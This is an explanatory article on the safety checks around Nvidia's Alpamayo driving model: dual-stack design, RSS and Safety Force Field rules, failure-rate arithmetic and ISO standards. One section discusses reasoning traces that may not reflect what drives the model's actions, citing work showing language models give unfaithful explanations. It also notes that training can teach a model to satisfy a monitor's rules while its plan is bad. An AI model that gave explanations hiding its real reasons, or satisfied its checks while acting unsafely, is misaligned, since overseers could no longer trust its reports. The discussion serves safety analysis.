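By late 2026, Nvidia was describing algorithmic safety as Alpamayo paired with "independent safety checks". The Alpamayo Stack page refers to "independent safety safeguards" and also mentions runtime monitoring, but doesn't explain it.

The two stacks use different algorithms and may use different sensors. According to Nvidia's fact sheet *LLM Info* (2026), the published Alpamayo models take in camera video, text and the car's recent motion, but no radar or lidar. If the classical stack also uses radar and lidar, it can detect an obstacle that the cameras miss in low sun. This difference in sensors seems the best argument for calling the checks independent, although the model that goes into the car may have other inputs.

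However, dirt on a camera can degrade the input to both stacks. In the Mercedes CLA, a Level 2 car, both stacks also run on a single Orin chip, according to RoboHorizon. Level 4 cars on DRIVE Hyperion have two Thor chips, but Nvidia hasn't said whether each stack runs on its own chip.

Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance chips and software, has published a comparable design called Primary-Guardian-Fallback. The Guardian checks whether the Primary system's output is valid. The car uses that output if it is and the Fallback's if it isn't. If only the Guardian fails, it may reject a good plan, but the car then follows a good plan from the Fallback. At least two of the three have to fail before the car follows a bad plan.

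Nvidia's design may not have this property. Wu's account suggests that the classical stack supplies both the check and the fallback plan. If so, a phantom obstacle in its world model could by itself cause the software to reject a good plan and then brake unnecessarily. But Kani told Chen that "classical safety guardrails" work together with the two stacks, so the check may be more separate than Wu's description implies.

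### What Alpamayo supplies

Alpamayo 2 Super, whose weights Nvidia released in August 2026, takes video from up to seven cameras, text such as navigation instructions, and the car's recent motion. A reasoning network with 32 billion parameters interprets the scene and writes the reasoning trace. A smaller network, the "action expert", then produces the path. (Nvidia now counts 34 billion parameters in all. The 32 billion in its first announcement left out the action expert.)

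The path has 64 points, one for every tenth of a second over the next 6.4 seconds, each with a position and an orientation. Internally, the model represents the path as a series of accelerations and curvatures. Nvidia says this makes the path physically drivable, but a drivable path can still cause a collision with a pedestrian.

Paths in this form are convenient to check for safety because software can test at each of the 64 points whether the car's outline would overlap the predicted position of another road user, leave the drivable area or cross a stop line at a red light. At 50 km/h, the path extends 89 metres ahead, well beyond the 12 metres needed for emergency braking. But predictions of other road users' movements become less reliable over those six seconds, so the far end of the path is harder to judge.

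The model can also output "meta-actions", short labels for the planned manoeuvre, such as yield, stop or change lanes. *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights*, Nvidia's release post (2026), presents these labels as input for other planning software. Nvidia's technical post also suggests that an evaluator could check whether the path matches the label. For example, a path that accelerates into the junction when the label is "yield" indicates an error.

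This describes the large teacher model, and the distilled model in the car may produce different outputs. Wu told The Verge that the next generation of in-car models will have language built in. In its fact sheet, Nvidia expects the first production cars with distilled Alpamayo models around the end of 2026 or early 2027.

### Whether the reasoning matches the path

Alpamayo's design gives some reason to doubt that a safety monitor could rely on its reasoning traces. The action expert works from the reasoning network's internal representation rather than following the written trace as an instruction. The words and the path are therefore two outputs of one model, and they can disagree. Wu added that the reasoning is probably slower, and that the visual input drives the car's immediate reactions. His summary was roughly, "We don't know exactly what the model is doing."

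Nvidia has tried to make the model's reasoning and actions agree through training. For Alpamayo-R1, the first version, its researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model receives rewards for desirable outputs. According to *Training Cars to Reason*, they rewarded the model when its reasoning matched its subsequent actions, which they checked with simple rules. They also rewarded smooth, collision-free paths and reasoning that was close to reference examples. Nvidia reports a 37 per cent improvement in consistency between reasoning and action.

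That is a relative gain, which gives little indication of how often a trace matches its path. For example, a rise from 60 to 82 per cent would be a gain of about 37 per cent, but nearly one trace in five would still not match its path.

Consistency is also easier to achieve than faithfulness, which requires the stated reason to be the one that produced the action. If the trace reads "slowing for the cyclist" and the car slows down, the two are consistent even if the model was reacting to a shadow on the road. Turpin and colleagues demonstrated this problem in chatbots in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They made option A the right answer to every example question in a prompt, which pushed the models towards A on the next question. The models then justified their choice without mentioning the pattern. The experiment didn't involve driving, but it is a reason not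 to assume that Alpamayo's explanations are faithful.

A mismatch between the model's trace and its path would still be a useful warning. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the path is safe, because both may leave out the same cyclist. Training could also make the warning less useful if a monitor applied the same simple rules that Nvidia used for the rewards, because the model would already have learned to satisfy them, even when its path is bad.

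Nvidia mostly recommends the traces for work outside the car. Engineers can use them to find out whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or the choice of action, and the traces feed into Halos validation. This seems sensible, since an engineer has time to compare the trace with the video. Public documents don't show that Halos OS accepts or rejects a path based on its trace.

### A left turn with a hidden cyclist

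This example assumes a simple rule and made-up numbers. A robotaxi is waiting at a green light to turn left across oncoming traffic. A van is also waiting on the opposite side, and a cyclist behind it is riding towards the junction at 25 km/h and will go straight on.

In this planning cycle, the driving model outputs a path that starts the turn immediately. If the robotaxi accelerates at 1.5 m/s², its front will reach the cyclist's line, 8 metres ahead, after 3.3 seconds, and its rear will clear the line after 4.2 seconds. The cyclist, 25 metres from the same spot, will get there after 3.6 seconds, so they will collide.

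**The check rejects the plan.** The cyclist disappeared behind the van a second ago. Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 receive only four images per camera, covering 0.4 seconds, so the cyclist isn't in any of them. If the in-car model has a similarly short history, it may treat the lane as clear. The classical stack tracks objects over time and may still have an estimate of the cyclist's position. Suppose its rule requires a two-second gap between the robotaxi and anyone crossing its path. The plan fails, the control software receives the fallback plan, and the robotaxi stays where it is. A tenth of a second later, the driving model proposes another path and the check runs again.

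**The check misses the hazard.** This time the cyclist came out of a side street behind the van, and no sensor has had a clear view. The world model contains no cyclist, so the car's path passes every rule and becomes a "validated" plan. Whether the car stops in time depends on when the cyclist comes into view. If that happens 2.5 seconds into the turn, and the car needs 0.3 seconds to react before braking at 6 m/s², it stops just over half a metre short of the cyclist's path. If the cyclist appears half a second later, the car stops about two metres past that point, in the cyclist's way.

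A stricter rule could treat the space behind the van as if it contained a cyclist. The robotaxi would then creep forward until its sensors had a better view. This would prevent some collisions, but it would also slow the car at every junction with a parked lorry or a hedge. Nvidia hasn't said whether Halos Applications has such a rule.

**The check intervenes needlessly.** The cyclist disappeared behind the van, as in the first case, but then turned into a driveway. The classical stack still predicts a cyclist in the junction, so it rejects a safe path. If the robotaxi is waiting at the line, the rejection delays it by a few seconds and perhaps annoys the driver behind. If it has already started to turn, the rejection could stop it in the oncoming lane.

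The memory that prevented the collision in the first case causes the needless stop in the third. Engineers have to decide how long the system should remember an object that no sensor can detect, and any choice will produce some mistakes of both kinds. Se lists needless braking and unprotected intersections among the areas where Nvidia's Level 2 system still had to improve. Tuning can help only up to a limit, which the theory of safety monitors defines more precisely.

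### Driving models from other companies

It is unclear how many of Nvidia's checks will apply in cars that use another company's driving model, such as Nissan's with Wayve or Uber's Munich robotaxis with Autobrains. Axios' *Future of Mobility* reports that customers can take some or all of Nvidia's technology, and Nvidia invites developers to adopt or customise parts of Halos. A car can therefore be "built on Hyperion" without Halos Applications checking its path.

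Some checks would be easier than others to transfer to a partner's driving model. The isolation and watchdogs in Halos Core don't depend on who trained the model, provided the partner uses Halos Core. Emergency braking needs sensors and access to the brakes, and can work regardless of where the path came from. A plan check needs more cooperation, because the partner's model has to deliver its path in a format the check can read, and the check needs the authority to block it. Uncertainty signals are probably the hardest to transfer, because a confidence value of 0.9 may mean something quite different in another company's model.

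A partner that takes Halos OS without Nvidia's driving software may have to supply its own fallback planner. Nvidia's public list of Halos Applications includes perception and active safety but doesn't mention a planner that could drive the car by itself. In the 2025 diagram, that planner is part of the modular stack.

Customisation can also invalidate earlier tests. If a carmaker finds its robotaxi too cautious and reduces the two-second gap in the left-turn rule to one second, tests of the original rule no longer cover the car. Differences in traffic law make some changes unavoidable. A right turn on red, for example, is generally legal in California but illegal in New York City unless a sign permits it. Kani told Chen that partners must adapt Nvidia's open models and make them safe for their own products, while Nvidia validates the production software it supplies directly. Partners that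 bring a different model presumably have at least as much work to do.

### What Nvidia has not disclosed

Nvidia has explained the general design, but has not published enough for an outsider to judge how well the checks would work:

| Missing fact | What is public | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for choosing a plan | Three differing accounts | A confidence test and a safety check fail in different situations |
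| Thresholds, such as minimum gaps | Nothing specific | They determine the balance between missed hazards and needless stops |
| ASIL of each function | ASIL D for the operating system; general terms such as "functionally safe" for the classical stack | Emergency braking and a lane warning may need very different levels of rigour |
| Frequency of fallback plans | Tariq's remark that the car usually picks the AI's path | A rarely used fallback gets little testing on the road |
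| Return to the end-to-end model | Nothing specific | Switching back and forth could make the car swerve or brake erratically |
| Priority when braking and the planned path conflict | Nothing specific | Braking halfway through a manoeuvre can create a new hazard |

The largest gap is that emergency braking alone can't move the car out of the way once it has stopped. In a Level 2 car, the driver can override a false alarm with the accelerator, or drive away after a real one. If a robotaxi with no driver avoids a collision by braking to a halt in the middle lane of a motorway, it may cause another one by staying there.

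Reaching a minimal risk condition requires driving as well as braking. If the nearest safe place is 500 metres away and the car is travelling at 60 km/h, the fallback software has to drive for half a minute. It has to find a gap, change lanes and recognise whether the hard shoulder is free, perhaps in the same conditions that led it to reject the end-to-end plan. Wu told The Verge that the dual-stack design is the foundation for Level 4, but Nvidia has not published how far, how fast or in what conditions the classical stack can drive alone.

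## What theory says a safety monitor can guarantee

Engineers were using software they couldn't fully verify long before neural networks were used to drive cars. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Lui Sha developed the Simplex architecture, which pairs a complex, high-performing controller with a simple one that engineers can verify. Engineers work out in advance the "recoverable region", the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the machine safe. The complex controller may issue any command while the machine stays within this region. When the machine is about to leave it, a switch hands control to the simple controller. One of Sha's examples was the Boeing 777, which has flight-control software written for it and a second set that uses the control laws of the older 747.

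Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a similar pattern called doer/checker. The doer computes an action, and the checker tests whether it is acceptable. Engineers can then develop the doer to a lower safety rating and put most of the rigorous work into the checker, which is usually much smaller. In the basic version, a failed check shuts down the doer, which isn't enough for a driverless car on a motorway.

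In a car with Halos OS, the end-to-end driving model is the doer and the rule-based software is the checker. Checking a path is easier than planning one because a planner has to judge what other drivers intend and choose among many reasonable paths, while a checker only has to establish that one path is acceptable. Although the checker's rules are simple, they depend on complex perception software.

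### What a check needs in order to work

A checker can catch a hazard only if the hazard is in its input. In the left-turn example, the checker applied a correct rule but approved a dangerous path because the world model contained no cyclist.

The checker also has to act while the car can still avoid the crash. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a mobile robot so close to an obstacle that neither full braking nor the sharpest possible turn would prevent a collision. A controller that monitors only the current distance can let the robot get into this position. A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) that takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 8 m/s² needs 35 metres to stop. If the monitor triggers braking only when a stationary obstacle is 20 metres away, the car cannot stop in time.

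Finally, the car needs a safe action to take, and sometimes there isn't one. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a car on a busy motorway with other cars on every side. Any of them could steer into it, and no action it takes can rule out a collision. The car could avoid all such situations only by "staying in the parking lot".

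Under formal models of safe driving, the guarantee is roughly that the car won't cause a crash, given certain assumptions about how everyone else behaves, not that it will never be in one.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and the 40-metre gap

The three authors work at Mobileye, and their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), tries to express the legal duty of care in mathematics. An RSS rule has a condition the car must maintain and a "proper response" for when the condition is about to fail. In Simplex terms, the condition marks the edge of the recoverable region and the proper response is the simple controller.

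The simplest rule is not to hit the car in front. The rear car must leave enough room to stop even if the front car suddenly brakes hard. The minimum gap is:

d = v₁t + ½at² + (v₁ + at)² / 2b₁ − v₂² / 2b₂

- d is the gap between the front of the rear car and the back of the front car. If the formula gives a negative number, the minimum gap is zero.
- v₁ is the speed of the rear car and v₂ the speed of the front car.
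- t is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- b₁ is the least braking the rear car will apply after responding.
- b₂ is the hardest braking the rear car expects from the front car.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, the response time is 0.5 seconds, and the rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s² before it responds. The rear car then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10 metres during the response time, plus 0.25 metres from accelerating. By then it is travelling at 21 m/s and needs another 55.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres. The minimum gap is therefore 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or 40.4 metres, which is about two seconds of driving at 20 m/s.

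A car can usually brake much harder than 4 m/s². But *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) defines the proper response in this situation as the hardest *comfortable* braking, and the choice makes a large difference:

| Change to the example | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 22.0 m |
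| Rear car brakes at 8 m/s², like the front car | 12.8 m |
| Response takes 1 second | 56.5 m |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| Front car may stop instantly | 65.4 m |
| Slippery road halves both braking rates | 70.5 m |
| Both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 79.1 m |

The proof that this rule works is fairly short. Before the cars can collide, the gap has to fall below the minimum. At that moment, the rear car still has just enough room to respond and stop, even in the worst case the assumptions allow. It must then keep braking until the gap is safe again or it has stopped, and it may not start moving while the gap is too small. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes too small, so it covers the whole journey. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies this rule and the rule for two cars approaching each other. For approaching cars, both stopping distances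 count in full, so two cars with the rear car's values from the example would need 131 metres between them.

With several cars nearby, the software can calculate the limit for each one separately and obey the strictest. This works because RSS never requires a car to speed up because of a tailgater. If it did, a car with a tailgater behind it and a braking car ahead would be required to speed up and slow down at the same time.

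The proof fails if an assumption is wrong. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, a rear car following at exactly 40.4 metres and braking at only 4 m/s² will hit it at about 23 km/h. Assuming that other cars can stop almost instantly would make normal traffic impossible, because the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to settle the values. Nvidia says it has contributed to IEEE 2846, a standard about such assumptions.

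RSS also limits the situations it covers. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, explicitly excludes collisions caused by comets. The car isn't responsible for such a collision, or for one caused by another driver cutting in recklessly. This seems reasonable for assigning blame, but passengers also care about crashes that are someone else's fault. One RSS principle does require a car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another, but that principle can't come with a guarantee.

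### Nvidia's Safety Force Field

Nvidia has its own model, the Safety Force Field (SFF). *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019) starts with a "safety procedure" for each road user. A car's procedure is to brake to a stop at or above a minimum rate while driving straight or settling into its lane. The car's "claimed set" is all the space it could occupy at each moment while following the procedure, with any braking from the gentlest permitted to the hardest physically possible. When two claimed sets are about to overlap, both road users must take an action at least as good as their safety procedure.

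A car that brakes according to the procedure doesn't enlarge its claimed set. If every car starts braking this way before the sets overlap, the sets never overlap and the cars don't collide.

To handle steering as well as braking, SFF has a number called the safety potential, P, which is zero when two claimed sets are apart and positive when they overlap. If x₁ and x₂ describe the positions and motion of the two road users, the change in P over time has two parts:

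dP/dt = (∂P/∂x₁)(dx₁/dt) + (∂P/∂x₂)(dx₂/dt)

Each road user's behaviour contributes to the change in danger. A car can't control the other driver's contribution, but it can keep its own from being positive. If both road users do this, the danger cannot increase. The software compares possible combinations of steering and braking with the safety procedure and rules out any that do worse. For example, if another car cuts in from the right, the software may allow braking and steering left but not accelerating or steering right.

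If the two cars travel at 20 m/s and brake constantly at the same rates as before, SFF gives a gap of 25 metres with no allowance for reaction time. Nistér and colleagues leave developers to add their own margin for delays. Half a second at constant speed adds 10 metres, and allowing for acceleration brings the total to 40.4 metres, so in this simple case SFF and RSS give the same gap when their assumptions match.

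SFF considers distances along and across the road together. Nistér and colleagues argue that this lets a car edge diagonally into a congested lane, which a model that checks the two directions separately would forbid. But SFF clearly resembles RSS, and Mobileye, in a post about RSS, accused Nvidia of imitating its work. Mobileye published RSS in 2017. The introduction to SFF dates from 2019 but refers to a mathematical paper that Nvidia also dates to 2017.

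SFF leaves out most traffic rules because its designers didn't want collision avoidance to depend on whether the software had read a sign or traffic light correctly. This makes the checker simpler and more robust, but SFF would not prevent the illegal right turn on red, and neither would emergency braking. Another layer has to handle traffic lights and right of way.

At blind corners, SFF assumes that road users it can't see are present wherever they could reasonably be, moving at reasonable speeds. This is the kind of stricter rule that the left-turn example called for. Because pedestrians can change direction abruptly, SFF can allow for them to run in any direction, up to a maximum speed.

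Ng, in *DRIVE Labs*, describes SFF as an independent supervisor that can veto the main planner's commands and then choose the safe combination of steering and braking that changes the original plan least. Ng calls SFF "provably safe" provided that all road users comply with it and that perception and vehicle controls stay within their design margins. Real drivers fail to comply every day. If a neural network misses a pedestrian, perception is outside its design margins, and the proof no longer establishes whether the car will stop.

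### Reachability and safety zones

RSS and SFF prescribe a response, mainly braking, and check whether it would still work. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability covers every manoeuvre the car could make. For each combination of positions and speeds, software calculates the smallest distance there would be between the car and another road user if the car did everything possible to keep away and the other did the worst thing the assumptions allow. If this distance is zero or less, there is no longer a guarantee that the car can avoid a collision.

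In principle, this gives the largest possible recoverable region, so the checker doesn't have to intervene earlier than necessary. However, the calculation grows rapidly with the number of variables. With 100 values for each variable, four variables have 100 million combinations and six have a trillion. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* describes using a learned function to estimate safety from what the robot currently observes. This is much faster, but it puts a learned component inside the checker, which engineers also have to verify.

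Sever Topan and colleagues at Nvidia have also used reachability to decide which perception mistakes matter. Standard measures of object detection can count a missed pedestrian the same whether the person is about to step in front of the car or walking away from it. *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) describes how Topan and colleagues use reachability to draw a safety zone around the vehicle, based on the worst-case movements of other road users within a certain time. A missed object is a safety problem if it is inside the zone, but may not be if it is outside.

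### Which of these models Halos uses

Only the reachability zones have a clear connection to Halos in Nvidia's own documents. *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, a 2026 technical brief by Topan, Anand and colleagues, includes the zones among its tools for analysing simulation results, which are used after a simulated drive to check whether the car met its safety requirements. The brief doesn't describe the zones as a monitor inside the car.

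The evidence that Halos OS uses SFF is weaker. Spyrosoft, an engineering company that offers help with Nvidia's driving platform, calls SFF a Halos application and says it sits behind both driving stacks as the last override before the controls, but gives no source. Nvidia doesn't mention SFF in its 2025 launch post, its product brief, its robotaxi post or its current overview of vehicle safety. The older DriveWorks 3.5 reference documents an SFF module, in a release labelled "For Test and Development only". The deterministic guardrails in Halos Applications may contain SFF or something derived from it, but we can't assume that the SFF proofs apply to Halos OS.

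None of these Nvidia documents ties RSS to Halos, which is unsurprising, since RSS comes from a competitor.

### How shared blind spots limit the failure rate

A formal proof covers what happens when its assumptions hold. To estimate how often the whole system fails, engineers also need to know how often those assumptions don't hold.

Suppose a driving model makes one critical error every 10,000 hours, meaning an error that would cause a serious crash if nothing intervened. The rate of dangerous failures is then:

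dangerous failures per hour = critical errors per hour × share of errors the check misses

Topan and colleagues estimate that developers have to demonstrate a failure rate of roughly one per 10 million to 100 million hours. To reach one per 100 million hours, the check can miss only one critical error in 10,000.

This is hard to achieve if the model and the check share weaknesses. Suppose that 1 per cent of critical errors have a cause, such as low sun or dirt on a camera, that also blinds the check. The system will then fail dangerously at least once per million hours, however good the check is otherwise. If c is the share of errors that blind both and q is the share of the remaining errors that the check misses, the total share it misses is:

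c + (1 − c)q

With c at 1 per cent and q at 0.1 per cent, the system has 1.1 dangerous failures per million hours. Reducing q to zero only lowers the rate to 1.0, so engineers would do better to work on the shared causes or the driving model.

A fleet of 10,000 robotaxis that each drive ten hours a day would have a failure about every 1,000 days at a rate of one per 100 million hours, and every ten days at a rate of one per million hours.

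The calculation leaves out several things:

- **Some missed errors do no harm.** The lane may be empty, or another driver may get out of the way. This makes the real crash rate lower.
- **The fallback can fail.** If the check catches an error but the fallback plan then fails 1 per cent of the time, the result is again about one dangerous failure per million hours, even with no shared blind spots.
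- **Errors cluster.** A model may drive for months without a critical error and then make several in one foggy night, when the check is also at its worst.
- **The check can cause crashes.** Unnecessary braking has risks of its own, which the formula ignores.

A check that runs ten times a second also gets several chances to catch a lasting error. But these chances aren't independent, because a cyclist who is hidden in one camera image is probably still hidden in the next.

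### Missed hazards and false braking

A more cautious check causes more needless stops, as in the left-turn example, so developers need to limit how often they happen. Topan and colleagues give an example of a requirement for Level 2 emergency braking, under which the car may brake for a "ghost" at high speed no more than once every 10,000 hours. If a check runs ten times a second, that allows one false alarm in 360 million checks. Even at that rate, a check that caught nearly every critical error would make about as many false interventions as justified ones, because the driving model in the example above makes only one critical error every 10,000 hours.

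False braking is dangerous mainly because of the car behind. Suppose a robotaxi travelling at 20 m/s brakes at 8 m/s² for a phantom obstacle. A human driver following 20 metres behind at the same speed, who takes one second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², will hit it at about 36 km/h. Under RSS, the driver would be responsible for following too closely, but many people do follow that closely, so developers have to account for it.

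Software that analyses simulations can be more sensitive than a monitor in a driverless car. Topan and colleagues tune theirs to report too much rather than too little, and people then review the results to remove the false alarms. A monitor in a car has to decide within a fraction of a second, without anyone to review its decision.

Combining several perception systems can reduce both kinds of mistake. Nistér and colleagues propose computing the SFF limits separately for at least three redundant systems and allowing only the actions that a majority of them permit. For illustration, suppose each of three systems misses 1 per cent of hazards and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of harmless situations, and that their mistakes are independent:

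| Rule for intervening | Hazards missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Any one system detects a hazard | 1 in a million | About 3 in 100 |
| At least two detect it | 3 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| All three detect it | About 3 in 100 | 1 in a million |

The majority rule is a good compromise, but it misses 3 hazards in 10,000, more than the 1 in 10,000 from the earlier calculation. Matching that figure would require each system to miss no more than about 1 hazard in 170. Shared blind spots raise the miss rate here too. If one hazard in 1,000 blinds all three systems at once, the majority rule misses about 13 in 10,000 instead of 3.

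Experiments with robots give some idea of how often monitors intervene in practice. The robot in *G2-Nav* (2026) navigates among people using a vision-language model, a neural network that processes images and text. A simpler "reflex" layer uses lidar to check the strip, 0.8 metres wide, that the robot will cover in the next 1.5 seconds if it keeps its current speed and turning rate. It treats lidar points in the strip as an immediate threat if they don't belong to anything the system has already registered. At a walking pace of 1 m/s, the strip is 1.5 metres long.

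On recordings from SCAND, a dataset of people steering robots through public spaces, the reflex layer activated 18 times, or about three times an hour. When the robot drove itself among people, the layer activated ten times, or about 20 times an hour. The second rate is not very precise because it comes from only about half an hour of driving, but it suggests that a monitor may intervene much more often once the learned planner is in control, and that developers can't rely on recordings of human driving to predict how often. The activation counts don't show how many interventions were necessary. They are also weak evidence about a car on a motorway, because a robot at walking pace can stop almost anywhere.

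### Whether the checks can be independent enough

The driving model and the classical stack may have too much in common for Nvidia's "independent safety checks" to be independent. They share cameras and may share training data. If Nvidia trained the neural networks in both stacks on data from the same vehicles, the same unusual object may be missing from both training sets. Using different algorithms doesn't solve this by itself. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson asked programmers to independently write 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their mistakes had been independent, probably because some inputs were difficult.

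Errors in shared labels could be even harder to notice. Topan and colleagues warn that a systematic error in automatic lane labels can spread through a safety argument and bias the result. If engineers train and test both stacks on the same faulty labels, the test may show no error.

The best reply is still that the two stacks may use different sensors. Lidar can detect that something solid is in the way without recognising what it is. A network that has never encountered a sofa on a motorway may ignore it in the camera image, but a simple geometric rule can still stop the car based on the lidar points. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on the same principle when they call for at least two independent subsystems to detect any object. If two subsystems are independent and each fails once in about 32,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours.

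This reply is convincing for solid obstacles but less so for the rest of driving. Lidar and radar can't tell whether a traffic light is red, so a second check on the light probably needs a camera too. Nistér and colleagues note that cars usually perceive paths with less redundancy than obstacles, which is one reason SFF can work without lane markings at low speeds. At high speeds, it needs the shape of the road to determine what counts as a safe manoeuvre.

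The strength of the reply also depends on the car. Spyrosoft describes lidar as an independent way to validate perception in Nvidia's Level 4 design, but the Level 2 Mercedes CLA has no lidar, so its driving record will provide little evidence of how well lidar compensates for camera errors in a robotaxi.

Nvidia says in its safety report that it uses dependent failure analysis, a method for finding causes that could disable several parts at once. This is the right kind of analysis, but the report doesn't include a figure for how many errors the two stacks share. Measuring this through ordinary driving would be slow. If a critical error occurs once every 10,000 hours, a fleet would need to drive 100 million hours to collect 10,000 errors, and a check that just met the target would be expected to miss only one of them. Engineers can learn more by deliberately creating difficult conditions,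 for example by covering a camera, adding glare to recorded images or placing unfamiliar objects on a test track, and then counting how often both stacks make errors at the same time.

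## Which standards and regulations apply to which part

Dependent failure analysis comes from ISO 26262, one of six standards that developers can use to argue that a driverless car is safe enough. All six are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. Lawmakers mostly require manufacturers to show that the whole car is safe and let them choose which standards to use.

### Six standards and the layers they cover

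ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, covers weaknesses in the design and doesn't use the letter grades that ISO 26262 gives to hazards caused by faults. Engineers look for "triggering conditions" that expose these weaknesses, such as low sun on a wet road. If they know a scenario is hazardous, they improve the design or exclude the scenario from the ODD. They also search for unknown hazards, by driving and simulation, until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The developers choose the limit on acceptable risk and have to justify it. In its safety report, Nvidia gives the example that failures to detect a pedestrian must be "sufficiently rare".

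ISO/PAS 8800, from December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles, including requirements for neural networks, the choice of training data, testing, and monitoring after release. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can publish with less agreement among its members than a full standard needs. (Nvidia's safety report still describes it as being in development.)

UL 4600, written mainly by Koopman, is an American standard for the safety case of a product that works without a human driver. It lists many hazards and common mistakes that the safety case must address, but it doesn't set a pass mark or include a road test. ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, is a guide to designing and testing Level 3 and Level 4 systems as a whole.

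ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity. An attacker could deliberately cause problems that the other standards treat as accidental, for example by changing the hypervisor's configuration. Engineers list possible attacks, estimate how feasible and harmful each one is, and choose protections.

| Standard | Question it addresses | Where it mainly applies | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Can a fault cause harm? | Halos Core, Halos SDK and the program code of Halos Applications | A hung camera driver must not stop the braking software |
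| ISO 21448 | Can the car be dangerous when nothing is broken? | Driving model, Halos Applications and the sensors | Both stacks miss a cyclist |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Is there enough evidence for the neural networks? | Driving model and the perception networks that supply the rules | An unusual object is missing from the training data |
| UL 4600 | Does the whole safety case hold up? | Vehicle, operation and maintenance | A robotaxi stops in a motorway lane |
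| ISO/TS 5083 | Is the driving system well designed and tested? | All driving functions together | The car switches to its fallback plan |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Can an attacker cause harm? | All in-vehicle layers and the cloud layer, Halos Infra | Someone sends the car a forged update |

The third column is inferred from what each layer does. Topan and colleagues name the first four standards as the basis of Nvidia's safety case, and the accreditation of Nvidia's inspection lab also covers cybersecurity. Neither their list nor the accreditation includes ISO/TS 5083.

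### Rating a loss of braking

Under ISO 26262, engineers combine a malfunction with a driving situation and rate the result on three scales:

| Scale | Lowest class | Highest class | Loss of all braking in traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | S0: no injuries | S3: life-threatening or fatal injuries | S3 |
| Exposure to the situation | E0: practically never | E4: more than 10 per cent of driving time | E4 |
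| Controllability | C0: easy to control | C3: fewer than 90 per cent of people could avoid the harm | C3 |

The standard has a table that converts the three classes into an ASIL, but adding the numbers gives the same result. A total of 10 is ASIL D, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. Anything lower, or a zero on any scale, requires only ordinary quality management (QM). Loss of all braking scores 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, which is ASIL D.

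Driverless cars are harder to develop because no driver can step in when something fails. Suppose there is a milder fault, in which the computer can no longer operate the brakes but the pedal still works. In a Level 2 car, if at least 99 per cent of drivers would press the pedal in time, the fault is C1 and the total is 8, or ASIL B. In a robotaxi with no driver, the same fault is C3 and therefore ASIL D.

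Exposure measures how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous, not how often the fault occurs. Engineers assign the ASIL to a safety goal, such as "the car must always be able to brake". Every part that could defeat this goal inherits the rating. This includes the operating system under the braking software, which is why an operating system for driverless cars needs ASIL D.

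ISO 26262 suggests that random hardware failures should violate a safety goal less than once in 100 million hours at ASIL D, and less than once in 10 million at ASIL B. These limits are close to the failure rates that Topan and colleagues want developers to demonstrate for the whole car, but they cover only failures of this kind in hardware. For software, the standard requires more rigorous design, review and testing as the ASIL rises, but sets no failure rate.

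### How an unrated planner shifts the burden to the checker

Developing everything to ASIL D is expensive, so ISO 26262 allows "decomposition". Engineers can split a requirement between two redundant elements and develop one or both to a lower rating, if each element can meet the requirement alone and the two are sufficiently independent. An ASIL D requirement can become B plus B, C plus A, or D plus QM. Integrating the two elements still requires ASIL D rigour, and the limits on hardware failures don't change.

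If nobody can justify an ASIL for the neural driving model, the model counts as QM, and the requirement "do not steer or accelerate into another road user" can only be split into D plus QM. The checker then has to meet ASIL D by itself, however rarely the model makes a mistake.

The requirement also applies to the perception software that supplies the checker's world model. Developers could split it again, with lidar and cameras each detecting obstacles at ASIL B. That seems workable for solid obstacles but not for a red traffic light, because lidar can't detect its color.

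Needless braking is also a hazard. The driving model cannot prevent it because the checker's output overrides the model's, so the checker alone must meet that safety goal. If the classical stack supplies the fallback plan, it also needs a suitable rating. Without published ratings for these functions, outsiders can't tell whether Nvidia uses decomposition here.

Even a perfect ASIL decomposition covers only malfunctions. Bad decisions fall mostly under ISO 21448, which has no ASILs to divide between components. It's still useful to ask how much of the safety argument depends on the checker, but the label "ASIL D checker plus QM planner" does not indicate how often the checker will miss a cyclist.

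### Parts certified before the car exists

Nvidia sells the same operating system to many carmakers and can't know every car that will use it. ISO 26262 allows a supplier to develop such a part as a "safety element out of context", based on assumptions about what the future car will require of the part and how the rest of the car will behave. An assessor can certify the result. The supplier lists the assumptions in a safety manual, and the carmaker has to show that they hold in its vehicle.

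Suppose an operating system's manual states the assumption that another computer takes over within 500 milliseconds of an error signal, but a carmaker measures 800 milliseconds in its own design. At 100 km/h, the car travels an extra 8.3 metres before the other computer takes over. The carmaker cannot rely on the certificate here, even though the operating system works as certified. It has to speed up the switch or show by a new analysis that the longer gap is safe.

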